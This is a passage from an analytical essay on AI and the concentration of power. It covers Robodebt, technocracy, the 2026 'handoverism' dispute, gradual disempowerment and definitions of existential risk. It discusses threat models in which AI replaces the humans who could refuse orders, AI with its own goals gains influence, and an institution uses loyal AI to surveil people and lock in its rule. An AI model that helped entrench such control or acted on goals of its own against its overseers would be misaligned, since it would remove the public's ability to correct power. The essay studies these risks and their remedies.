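A government can also replace one supplier more easily than a whole army. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier, and Hegseth's officials ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). If every capable supplier set the same limits, the government would find it harder to get a replacement, but it could still run an open-weight model without anyone's permission.

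Developers could instead train the model itself to refuse unlawful orders. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, similarly argues that AI agents should have legal duties of their own and refuse to break the law for their users. A model, unlike its supplier, would receive the order directly, and it has no family for anyone to threaten.

The weakness of this idea is that copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a model recognises and refuses an unlawful order 90% of the time. If 10,000 machines running it receive the same order, there may be a 10% chance that all of them obey. Ten thousand soldiers who each had only a 12% chance of refusing would almost certainly stop the order. The person giving the order could also reword it and try again, or have engineers train the model not to refuse. Using several models from rival developers would help, as long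 as they didn't have the same faults.

Governments may not want such a model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at a hearing in the Anthropic case, Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". An army has good reason to fear a weapon that refuses a lawful order by mistake. But if buyers treat every possible refusal as a defect, developers will have little incentive to build in refusals that would protect the public.

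A more familiar safeguard is to require several people's consent before the machines can act. If 20 people each had an independent 12% chance of refusing an unlawful order, and any one of them could block it, the order would fail 92% of the time. A small group can therefore replace thousands of people only if each member has a veto that the machines can't bypass. Different institutions would also have to appoint the members, because a president who made all the appointments could choose 20 loyalists.

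## Rule by experts and automated administration

Technocracy is rule by people or systems whose authority rests on expertise rather than election or consent. Writers have worried for more than a century that modern government drifts towards it even if nobody seizes power. A veto over an army is a useful check only if the twenty people who hold it understand what they are approving, and elected politicians have a similar problem when overseeing civil servants.

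### Ministers and their experts

The German sociologist Max Weber described bureaucracy in *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920. Officials have training, work full time and keep the files, while the politician in charge of them is usually an amateur. Weber thought officials increased this advantage by keeping what they knew secret. He wanted parliament to have the power to question them and inspect their files.

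Weber also raised an early objection to the dependence argument. Some socialists expected workers to gain power because the economy couldn't do without them, and Weber replied that slaves had been indispensable too. He thought that being indispensable didn't by itself give officials power either. An occupying army could keep a country's bureaucracy running by replacing only the people at the top, which suggests that officials are often a weak check on whoever is in charge.

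In *The Managerial Revolution* (1941), the American writer James Burnham argued that managers were replacing capitalists as the ruling class, because owners had left production to the people who understood it. He thought power was moving from parliaments to government agencies in the same way. His forecasts were poor. He expected Germany to win the Second World War, and George Orwell complained that Burnham always predicted that whatever was happening would continue.

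The French sociologist Jacques Ellul put less emphasis on any ruling class. In *The Technological Society* (1954), he argued that efficient methods come to dominate every activity. Once experts agree on the most efficient method, a politician who rejects it has to defend a worse result, so the politician's choice becomes a formality. Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) added that the experts may not be in control either, because each understands only a small part of a large system. Winner also described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their goals to suit the tools they have. For example, an agency with software that finds overpayments might start to judge itself by how many the software finds.

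Experts can come to rule without anyone plotting it. Suppose a parliament passes a law on welfare benefits. The law needs rules for hundreds of situations, so ministers leave the details to specialists. The rules become so complicated that only the specialists can tell whether they work, and members of parliament who want to know have to ask the people whose work they are judging. Legislatures can hire their own experts but don't always keep them. The US Congress, for example, closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 to save money.

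### Decisions that nobody can follow

The legal philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), applied this worry to software. By "algocracy" he means a system of government organised around algorithms, which determine what information people in the system see and how they can act on it. He isn't describing machines that seize power for themselves. His argument is short:

1. Legitimate public decisions must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
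2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for people to do either.
3. This reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher thinks that when a tax agency uses software to pick out likely tax evaders, people must be able to examine and challenge the factors it uses, though he doesn't expect them to read the code. Knowing what the software does isn't enough. He says such scrutiny is difficult because companies and governments keep their algorithms secret, machine-learning systems develop rules that even their programmers struggle to explain, and each algorithm interacts with many others. He compares the result to an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is space. The workers know the purpose of the arrangement, but they can't find anything without the software.

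He accepts that refusing to use algorithms would have drawbacks. Algorithms can detect tax evasion that understaffed agencies miss, and they might be less prejudiced than officials. He doubts that human review would solve the problem, because some systems will be too complex for anyone to review and only specialists could review the rest, which would put citizens back under the rule of experts.

The argument sets a high standard for legitimacy, since few people understand the whole tax code or take part in their own audits. Danaher replies that we may have to tolerate this but shouldn't cherish it. A more modest standard would require only that someone independent be able to understand a decision and overturn it. For example, patients who can't follow a surgeon's reasoning can still get a second opinion.

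### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used simple arithmetic, failed even the modest standard for several years. Australians who receive benefits report their earnings every fortnight, but the tax office's records often show only a total for the year. From 2015 the Department of Human Services used software to compare the two. If they didn't match and the person supplied no further evidence, the software spread the annual figure evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt.

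Suppose a student works for half the year, earning A$1,500 a fortnight, and then studies for the other half on a benefit of A$450 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$400. She earns nothing while she is studying, so she is entitled to all of it. But her annual income of A$19,500 averages A$750 a fortnight:

Supposed overpayment per fortnight: (A$750 − A$400) × 0.5 = A$175

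Supposed debt for 13 fortnights: A$175 × 13 = A$2,275

The department tells a woman to repay A$2,275 that she doesn't owe. Peter Whiteford, a social policy expert who examined income averaging for the later inquiry, explained in The Conversation that the method assumes steady earnings, which many people on benefits don't have. Students were especially likely to suffer because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

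Officials had used averages before, but they had usually also checked with employers. Under Robodebt, people had to prove that they didn't owe the money, sometimes with payslips from as far back as 2010. The department had carried out about 20,000 of these checks a year, but by late 2016 it was sending 20,000 letters a week.

The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). That is about A$2,000 each, and most of them had very little. Many described their fear when debt collectors contacted them. The mothers of two young men who had killed themselves told the inquiry about the debts their sons had faced.

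### Who objected and how it ended

In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised that averaging income in this way would be unlawful unless parliament changed the law. The cabinet approved the scheme without knowing about this advice. By early 2017, people were publishing their stories under the name #NotMyDebt and journalists were investigating. Colleen Taylor, who worked on these cases at the department, had also warned its head by then that the debts were wrong.

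Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in 2017 that an average alone couldn't prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed the scheme. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt couldn't use them.

APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a financial regulator's summary of the inquiry, recounts that the government continued the scheme for almost three years after heavy public criticism began. In November 2019 the government stopped relying on averages alone. Days later it conceded a case that Victoria Legal Aid had brought for Deanna Amato, and the Federal Court declared her debt unlawful. A class action led to an A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020, and the government agreed in 2025 to pay another A$475 million.

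After the 2022 election, a new government set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). InDaily's *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report* (2023) reports that the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. She recommended creating a clear way to appeal against automated decisions, publishing the algorithms so that independent experts could examine them, and giving frontline staff better ways to report problems.

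Robodebt supports the view that automated rule is an old problem. The software only did division, so none of the difficulty came from machine learning. Officials had hidden the legal advice, and people told they owed money had to disprove the debts themselves. The case also counts against the strongest version of the dependence argument, because people on benefits had little work to withhold and still got their money back through courts, publicity and an election. But it took more than four years, and everyone who helped them was a human with some independence from the department.

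### Replacing the people who object

Advanced AI could do Taylor's job in addition to the calculations. If an agency also used AI to draft its legal advice and decide its appeals, fewer people would be able to notice that a scheme was unlawful or tell a journalist about it. Replacing soldiers with AI would weaken their power to refuse orders in the same way. AI could raise objections too, and a competent model might well have given the same legal advice that officials received in 2014 and disregarded. But a model's warning would help the public only if it reached somebody outside the agency.

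AI might make inquiries easier. Holmes needed 303 hours of hearings and 115 witnesses to find out who had known what. The law could require an agency run by AI to keep a complete record of every instruction and warning, and to let someone independent read it.

A separate problem arises if AI becomes better than the people who check it. Suppose an AI system gets 98% of benefit decisions right and a human reviewer gets 90% right, with independent mistakes. In 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, the reviewer will correctly reject 18 of the AI's 20 mistakes but also wrongly reject 98 of its correct decisions. If the reviewer has the final word, mistakes rise from 20 to 100. An efficient agency will therefore tell reviewers to defer to the AI, which means the review achieves nothing.

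It could instead send the 116 disagreements to a second, more careful reviewer, who might catch most of the 18 mistakes. People can therefore be useful checkers even when they are less accurate than the machine. But this works only for mistakes in individual cases. Robodebt's main fault was in the rule itself, and a reviewer who applied it perfectly would have approved every debt it produced.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They point out that one group can lose control while another keeps it, even with AI far below superintelligence. Under Robodebt, the people who received the letters lost control, but ministers could have cancelled the scheme at any time. Ministers who relied on AI for information about how a scheme was working might also lose control, even though they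 kept the legal power to cancel it. Farrell and Shalizi similarly expect that bureaucracies with AI will be hard to control from above.

The legal theorist Scott Veitch (2025) goes further in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, arguing that autonomous AI is moving beyond the law's reach altogether because it isn't a legal person and sanctions can't influence it. But Robodebt's software wasn't a legal person either, and the court dealt with the government that used it. Veitch is more convincing when he warns that states are building AI so deeply into their basic functions that it will be hard to remove. A judge may hesitate to stop a system if the country has no other way to pay pensions.

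### AI on the citizen's side

AI can also help people check what officials do. A student with a Robodebt letter could now ask a chatbot to explain the calculation, find the mistake and draft an appeal. A parliamentary committee could use AI to search thousands of documents for contradictions between what a minister said and what officials had advised. This would reduce the advantage that Weber said officials get from knowing the files.

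Danaher raised three objections to giving everyone a private AI assistant. Organisations with large datasets would gain more than individuals, most people couldn't build their own assistant and would have to trust whoever made it, and people might defer to its advice. Chatbots have weakened the first objection, since anyone can now use a capable model without owning any data. Trust is still a problem, especially if the same company supplies the government's AI and the citizen's. On deference, Danaher noted that the best human partners for chess computers were often those who interfered least. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little.

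An assistant also can't examine what a government keeps secret. In Robodebt the decisive document was the legal advice, and no AI could have criticised it without seeing it. Holmes wanted to end the automatic secrecy of cabinet documents, but the government rejected the proposal. AI makes checking easier, so it is most useful to citizens and legislatures that already have a right to the information and can act on it through a court or a vote.

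### The November 2026 dispute

By the autumn of 2026, people in the AI industry were arguing openly about whether AI should eventually be in charge. In October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard that the industry had a "silent consensus" that machines would replace people as the driving force in society. He said people agreed that this was inevitable, not that it was good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) criticised "handoverism", the idea that humanity should survive but entrust its future to a benevolent AI, and asked what part most people's consent would play.

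In the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published on 25 November, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Her sources were people familiar with internal discussions. She also quoted Amodei, who had said in February that when lives depend on a decision, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay, he had suggested a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources. But Mills noted that he had also said people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

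Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had mixed views on letting AI complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He thought society might need to limit how independently AI builds new AI, and to slow some uses so people can adapt to job losses. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*.

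Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei hadn't addressed his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and other Anthropic leaders' statements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's public record, but argues that none of the AI companies has a better plan. The companies' official positions are similar. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, points out that OpenAI's Sam Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" that month. The executives are also competitors, and Anthropic had gone public only a week earlier.

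Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks makes sense for cars and drugs, because people can count crashes and run clinical trials. It is less clear in public administration. Calculating a debt is a task, but under Robodebt the calculation also determined who had to pay the state. A government could hand thousands of such tasks to AI, each for a good reason, without deciding to let AI govern.

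OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such limits would address the problem of overseers who can't keep up, but the statement also calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI. The problem may appear first inside AI companies. Anthropic said Claude was already writing more than 90% of its code in September. A manager there who has to approve that code, perhaps after asking Claude to review it, is in much the same position as Weber's minister.

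## Whether people could resist and whether the loss could be reversed

Governments that don't understand an industry can sometimes learn to regulate it. In 1800 British officials had almost no way of knowing what went on inside a cotton mill. By 1850 inspectors could enter the mills, and the law limited the hours of most people who worked there. In *The Great Transformation*, the economic historian Karl Polanyi (1944) described reforms like these as part of a "double movement", in which markets kept expanding and a countermovement kept restricting them.

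Polanyi argued that markets treat labour and land as goods, although nobody produces people or land in order to sell them. In his view, control by the market alone would destroy both, so people fought back. He thought that governments had planned the free market, while the restrictions on it accumulated one by one without a plan. Some were minor, such as a rule that bakers had to clean their premises with soap and hot water every six months.

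If AI concentrates power, people might force a correction in the same way. Whether they could depends on what made the earlier corrections possible.

### How mill workers won a ten-hour day

British textile workers spent much of the 1830s and 1840s campaigning for a ten-hour day. An act of 1833 restricted children's hours and created four inspector posts, but adults still commonly worked twelve hours a day. In 1847 Parliament limited women and young people between 13 and 18 to ten hours a day. Mills couldn't run without these workers, so in practice the men's day got shorter too.

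Most of the workers couldn't vote, so they needed other kinds of leverage. In 1842, strikers shut mills across northern England by pulling the plugs out of steam boilers. The workers also had allies among the rich. Landowners had just lost a fight with manufacturers over tariffs on imported grain, and many were happy to vote for a law that manufacturers hated. John Fielden, who introduced the bill, owned cotton mills himself. Trade was so poor in 1847 that many mills were already running short hours, so a legal limit on hours would cost their owners little.

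Some owners then moved people in and out of the mill in shifts so complicated that inspectors couldn't tell who had worked for ten hours. A court accepted this practice in 1850. Parliament responded the same year by fixing the times between which women and young people could work, but gave owners an extra half-hour on weekdays in return.

Polanyi thought historians should ask why such groups won protection, since it is obvious why they wanted it. He answered that a group succeeds when it also serves other people's interests. In his account, landowners guarded the country's military strength, which still depended on men and soil. A state that needed fit soldiers had its own reason to care about conditions in the mill towns.

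If the mills had run without workers, nobody could have stopped them by striking. The workers would have had to hope that the landowners still voted against the manufacturers out of spite.

Harm alone doesn't produce a countermovement. Critics accused Polanyi of treating society as a being that knows how to protect itself. The sociologist Fred Block responded in *Polanyi's Double Movement and the Reconstruction of Critical Theory* (2008) by examining what makes protest effective. People need to be able to disrupt something by refusing to cooperate, for example by stopping work or blocking a road. They do better when elites disagree about how to respond and when democratic rights make repression harder. They also need enough trust in one another to take risks for people unlike themselves.

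Countermovements have often failed to appear. Living standards in Russia fell sharply during the market reforms of the 1990s, but there was often little protest. Block attributes this partly to the lack of any alternative besides the Soviet system, which few people wanted back. He also cites research that found no countermovement in colonies, because colonial rulers repressed people so effectively. In British India, according to Polanyi, millions of people died in famines because they couldn't afford the grain that railways could bring. A countermovement can also be worse than what it opposes. Polanyi traced fascism to a deadlock between workers, whose power lay in government, and owners, whose power lay in industry.

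### How losses could reinforce one another

People trying to reform one part of society usually rely on support from another. Voters can restrain companies, for example, and public opinion can restrain governments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could turn these connections against people without anyone planning it. A company that replaces its staff with AI can spend part of the savings on lobbying against limits on AI and persuading the public to accept it. Weaker rules then let the company replace more people. Governments also fear falling behind their rivals, and people attached to AI companions have reasons to defend them.

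Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. For example, a basic income funded by taxes on AI companies would make people depend on the government. If the government also regulated AI-made culture to protect them from manipulation, it would gain influence over what they saw and heard. More direct control over the government could help voters keep it in check, but only if AI hadn't already changed what they wanted.

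Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss of human influence to be permanent because a society that ran on AI could survive without meeting people's basic needs. Even the cruellest regimes of the past needed people, so people kept some influence, and a system that failed to meet those needs eventually collapsed. A country that kept people in charge at some cost to its economy might also lose power to countries that didn't.

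The economy, the state and culture clearly influence one another, but these links don't always favour the side that is ahead. One of Kulveit and colleagues' examples is the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence governments and public opinion. Smoking still fell, from about 42% of American adults in 1965 to fewer than 12% in 2022. Doctors, juries, officials and smokers who gave up all contributed, and the industry couldn't replace any of them. The argument about AI therefore depends less on the links than on whether AI replaces the people who can use them to resist.

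*Memetic Capture* (2026) gives a further reason to doubt that people would push back. People can recognise a loss of income or political power. But culture shapes what people want, so if AI changed their culture, they might come to want different things and never feel a loss that would lead them to boycott or vote against the change. This is possible but would be hard to test, because people's contentment would count as evidence for it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that governments respond to visible emergencies, so they might keep rescuing collapsing industries while people slowly lost influence.

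### Rulers without successors

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman consider how long an institution could stay in power if AI could do everything people can. They think the answer is at least millions of years, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. They go through the main reasons why governments have fallen in the past:

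1. Foreign enemies defeat them. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted for twelve years because Germany lost a war. An institution that dominated the whole world would have no foreign enemies.
2. Leaders die, and their successors may want something else. AI systems don't age, and an institution could keep copies of them in many places.
3. New technology spreads new values, as printing helped to spread Protestantism. A dominant institution could halt technological progress, or be so far ahead that no invention would help its opponents enough.
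4. Soldiers and officials change sides. AI that was loyal to the institution wouldn't, and it could also watch everybody else.

Rules written today would become unclear as the world changed. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could restart an untouched copy of its original AI and ask how the rules applied to a new case. Several copies could vote, so that the others could outvote a faulty one. If each of five copies had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong about once in 100,000 decisions. But copies of the same system may share a fault, and then extra copies would help much less.

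Immortality may not prolong dictatorships by much. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators evidently lose power for reasons other than aging. Replacing the soldiers and officials who might turn on a dictator would probably do more to keep him in office.

Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in is possible, not that it is likely. For it to happen, somebody would have to solve alignment, dominate the world and want to make the arrangement permanent. Holden Karnofsky had used lock-in to argue that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he called it a weak point of his case and described his own treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy". The same methods could also protect something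 good, such as an institution that only a democratic vote could change.

### Conflict as a brake

In most forecasts of gradual disempowerment, people lose influence without much resistance. Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objected to this in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026). He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as strikes, protests and political conflict. He thinks AI could divide people into two hostile camps, those who make their living from it and those who have lost work or freedom because of it.

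Jedlička mentions two British precedents. The Luddites, who began smashing textile machines in 1811, lost. The government sent thousands of soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in 1830 did better. The courts transported hundreds of them to Australia, but the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé found that farmers didn't bring the machines back on the old scale.

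Conflict over AI might also begin before the technology arrives. If enough people expect AI to take over their roles, they may act early enough to prevent it. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a social singularity. It would have a great advantage over a later revolt because the soldiers and engineers would still be human. He adds that many of the workers now under threat are highly skilled and may be better able to organise than earlier workers were.

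Jedlička's criticism is a little unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss why people might fail to coordinate, and they expect police with AI to make revolts much harder. But they say little about what would happen before the police had such AI. He accepts that escaping earlier dangers doesn't guarantee escaping this one, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the people it was meant to remove.

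Both sides could be right at different times. Suppose people have lost some of their influence, and the loss grows by 20% a year because each loss leads to others. Resistance shrinks the loss by 25% a year, multiplied by the share of influence that people still have:

10% lost: 20% growth − (25% × 0.9) = the loss shrinks by 2.5% a year

20% lost: 20% growth − (25% × 0.8) = no change

30% lost: 20% growth − (25% × 0.7) = the loss grows by 2.5% a year

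If people need influence in order to resist, early resistance is worth much more than late resistance. Suppose, for illustration, that people who have lost 10% of their influence slowly win it back, while people who have lost 30% keep losing more even though they resist just as hard. Nobody knows where the real turning point would be.

### Whether aligned AI would protect people

AI might help people resist. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that everyone could become powerless if developers found a cheap way to make each AI system do what its user wants. People could ask their AI where things were heading and tell it to protect their interests. They wouldn't have to understand everything it did, just as shareholders collect dividends from companies whose work they don't follow. AI could also make it easier to act together. For example, thousands of tenants could have their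 AI systems agree on common demands overnight.

One reply is that people want incompatible things. Someone may want to keep her influence but also want an easy life and no bad news. An AI system that helps her avoid thinking about politics is doing as she asks, even if she regrets it later. If it ignored that wish for her own good, it would be steering her, and she would lose some control in a different way.

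An example from Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, suggests that people might lose less from this than it seems. Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources, and AI with goals of its own controls 1%. The AI spends everything it has on shaping the future, while people spend a tenth of what they have on it and enjoy the rest. The AI then accounts for 1 of every 10.9 units spent on shaping the future, or about 9%. Its share of influence is about nine times its share of resources, but people still have most of the influence. They would be worse off if the AI also reinvested more than they did, because its share would keep growing.

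A bigger problem for Greenblatt's argument is that good advice doesn't give people leverage. An AI system can explain to an accountant why she is losing her bargaining power, but it can't make her employer need her. People with property and effective votes could use aligned AI to defend both, while people with neither would mostly just understand their situation better. Like Davidson's point about property, Greenblatt's argument also doesn't rule out a small group taking power from everyone else, which Greenblatt worries about too.

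### Votes, lawsuits and data centres in 2026

American politics in 2026 gives Jedlička some support. The law firm WilmerHale reported in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that candidates of both parties in the November midterm elections campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that people blamed on data centres. The Democrats won both houses of Congress. Transformer concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI decided few contests other than some local races and ballot measures. But the AI industry's campaign groups did badly, and groups that wanted stronger safety rules did well. Transformer thinks strong AI laws are now much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign them.

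On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced AI. Claims Journal reports that they rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' own leaders on the threat to humanity. But opponents of AI companies don't form a single movement. Two months earlier, subscribers had sued several of the same companies for allegedly agreeing to slow down.

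Opponents of data centres have been fighting projects one at a time. Data Center Watch, which tracks these campaigns, counted $64 billion worth of American projects that local opponents helped block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025. They stopped only $18 billion worth outright. A town council can withhold land and permits that an AI company needs, but the company can often build in another town.

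Like the people who fought Robodebt, these voters, plaintiffs and town councils have leverage that doesn't depend on strikes. Their resistance shows that people still notice what AI is doing to them and object to it, which *Memetic Capture* warns they may stop doing. But resisting is fairly easy in 2026, because AI companies still need workers, customers and building permits, and the people who count votes and judge lawsuits are human. The resistance also hasn't taken control of AI away from anyone yet.

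### What each remedy relies on

The main remedies differ in who has to keep them working, and in how well they would survive if people's labour mattered less.

| Remedy | What it relies on | How AI could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust law | A government that can do without the company it wants to restrain | The government comes to need the company's taxes or security systems |
| Redistribution | People who can punish a government that stops paying | People lose the power to strike, revolt or decide elections |
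| Worker bargaining | An employer who still needs the workers | AI does their jobs |
| Public or widely shared AI | Money for computers, and several independent bodies in charge | One official or company gains control of the computers |
| Limits built into models | Developers who install them and owners who can't remove them | Whoever controls training removes the limits |

Vincent and colleagues doubt that ordinary regulation will be enough, because AI companies have political influence, laws are slow to adapt, and governments struggle to coordinate. They want writers and researchers to bargain collectively and directly with developers over how their work may be used, what developers must report, and how much developers pay.

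Kulveit and colleagues regard many limits on AI, such as requiring people to make certain decisions, as stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get round limits that cost them more money. They also want researchers to measure how many major business decisions AI makes and how much money it spends unsupervised, so that people can tell whether they are losing influence. They admit that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment altogether.

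Checks on armed force have to come first, because a ruler whose machines obey only him can cancel every other concession. A law requiring several independent people to approve any use of military AI will be easiest to pass while armies still consist mostly of human soldiers. The same law should specify who may retrain those systems.

Control of computing power is urgent too, if a lead in AI can compound. A government can block a merger or pay for a public alternative more easily before it depends on one company. The size of a basic income is less urgent, because voters who keep control of their government can raise it later. A generous income wouldn't restore control they had lost. Share ownership is harder to postpone, because people who have lost their wages will struggle to buy shares.

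Workers have the least time to resist, because AI removes their bargaining leverage. The mill workers' shorter day lasted because they got it written into a law that inspectors enforced, so the next generation didn't have to win it again by striking. American dockworkers' ban on fully automated equipment is only in a contract, so they will have to bargain for it again when the contract expires in 2030.

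## The objection that political risks dilute the idea of catastrophic AI risk

Some people who worry about human extinction don't want it on the same list as issues like a ban on automated port equipment that expires in 2030. Some say that losing bargaining power, or even democracy, is by definition not existential. Others accept that it could be, but think preventing extinction matters more because nobody recovers from it. Still others worry that AI safety advocates who take up a political agenda would lose the trust of half the voters and be distracted from keeping AI under control.

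### What counts as existential

"Existential risk" sounds like a risk to humanity's existence, but the term also covers the risk that intelligent life survives and permanently loses its chance of a good future. *Existential risk is badly named*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, therefore proposes splitting the category into "extinction risks" and "stagnation risks". The post argues that people with most ethical views would want to prevent extinction, and treats the priority of preventing stagnation as a more open question.

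The term "existential risk" has covered more than extinction from the start. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defined it to include outcomes that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth. In one of Bostrom's examples, which is close to AI power concentration, a small group that controlled the first superintelligence might set up a world government that allowed only a tiny part of what a good future could contain. He also described a civilisation that drifts, gradually but irrevocably, away from everything people value, which resembles gradual disempowerment.

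The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), likewise counts an "unrecoverable dystopia" as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction and the permanent collapse of civilisation. He sorts dystopias by who wants them. A few people may impose one on everyone else, as in the worst cases of power concentration. People may be stuck in one that nobody wants because they can't coordinate to change it, as in many accounts of gradual disempowerment. Or they may want it because they are misguided, which is roughly what *Memetic Capture* warns about.

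The definitional objection is therefore strong against nearly every political outcome except permanent global dystopia. Bostrom wrote that a Nazi-style Reich lasting for a decade would be extremely horrible but still "endurable", because humanity could eventually recover. A permanent dictatorship in one country wouldn't count as an existential risk either, because in his scheme it would be terminal but local, like a genocide.

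Sienicki and Sienicki apply a similar standard to AI. They argue that concentration alone doesn't establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, and that spreading AI widely isn't automatically safe either. Together with Bostrom's requirement that the harm be global, their conditions mean that anyone who calls a case of AI power concentration existential has to show three things:

1. The people or systems in power would make the future drastically worse. A monopoly that overcharges its customers doesn't do that.
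2. The loss would affect humanity as a whole, so there would be no free country left from which change might come.
3. Every realistic way back would stay closed. Showing that people haven't recovered by a certain date isn't enough.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. Finnveden and colleagues try to meet it with their argument about lock-in, but that argument applies to an institution that already dominates the world. *Position*, the conference version of *Gradual Disempowerment*, claims an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence, which would meet the condition if it happened. In the Marginal Revolution post *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen called this one of the smarter arguments he had seen, but he was "very far from convinced" and asked when humans were ever in control. He has a point about humanity as a whole, which has never had a plan for civilisation.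 But people can still remove a government or refuse to buy a product, and they could lose those powers.

The word "humanity" is also a problem, because if one man ruled the world through AI, a human being would still be in charge. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that their measure of human agency leaves open how influence is distributed among people. Ord's category fits this case better, because a permanent dystopia would be an existential catastrophe whoever ran it.

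It is also hard to decide when the catastrophe has happened. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves compares definitions based on what an event eventually leads to with definitions based on the prospects at the time. Suppose a faction seizes the world with AI and has a 90% chance of keeping it forever, but people overthrow it after 30 years. This was an existential catastrophe if judged by humanity's prospects on the day of the coup, but not if judged by the eventual result. The two kinds of definition rarely lead to different verdicts about extinction, since nobody is left to reverse it, but they easily can about political disasters.

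### A catastrophe worth 100 billion dollars

Most surveys use a much less strict standard. In the survey of 272 experts by Saeri and colleagues, power centralisation scored 3.47 out of 5 for severity. Three risks tied for first at 3.49: dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks. On average, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from power centralisation by 2030 at 18% (95% confidence interval 12% to 25%). With pragmatic precautions, the estimate was 11%, compared with 9% for AI misalignment. A reader could easily conclude that concentrated power is a slightly bigger danger than misaligned AI.

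The survey's definitions don't support that conclusion. The category also covered inequality, and an outcome counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion or "authoritarian lock-in". Saeri and colleagues admit that these thresholds may not be equivalent, and suggest that lock-in might belong with more than 100 million deaths.

An ordinary monopoly could arguably cause a loss of $100 billion. Menlo Ventures estimates that businesses spend about $176.8 billion a year on AI. If 12% of that were overcharging, they would lose $21.2 billion a year, or $106 billion over the survey's five years. A competition regulator would take that seriously, but it would not end humanity's potential. The average of 18% may therefore combine answers from experts who had such losses in mind with answers from experts who were thinking of a world dictatorship.

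A stricter threshold produces very different estimates. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths gave probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. But a threshold based on deaths would miss a permanent dictatorship that kept everyone alive.

The low threshold doesn't fully explain the experts' concern. When Saeri and colleagues asked them to choose the three risks that worried them most, without any figures, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. This is good evidence that experts take the broad problem seriously, but very little evidence about permanent harm, which a five-year forecast can't measure.

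### Whether extinction matters more because it lasts

Longtermists, who think that improving the far future is one of the most important things people can do now, used to focus on extinction. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (May 2026), Michelle Hutchinson asked why so many had turned to risks such as extreme power concentration.

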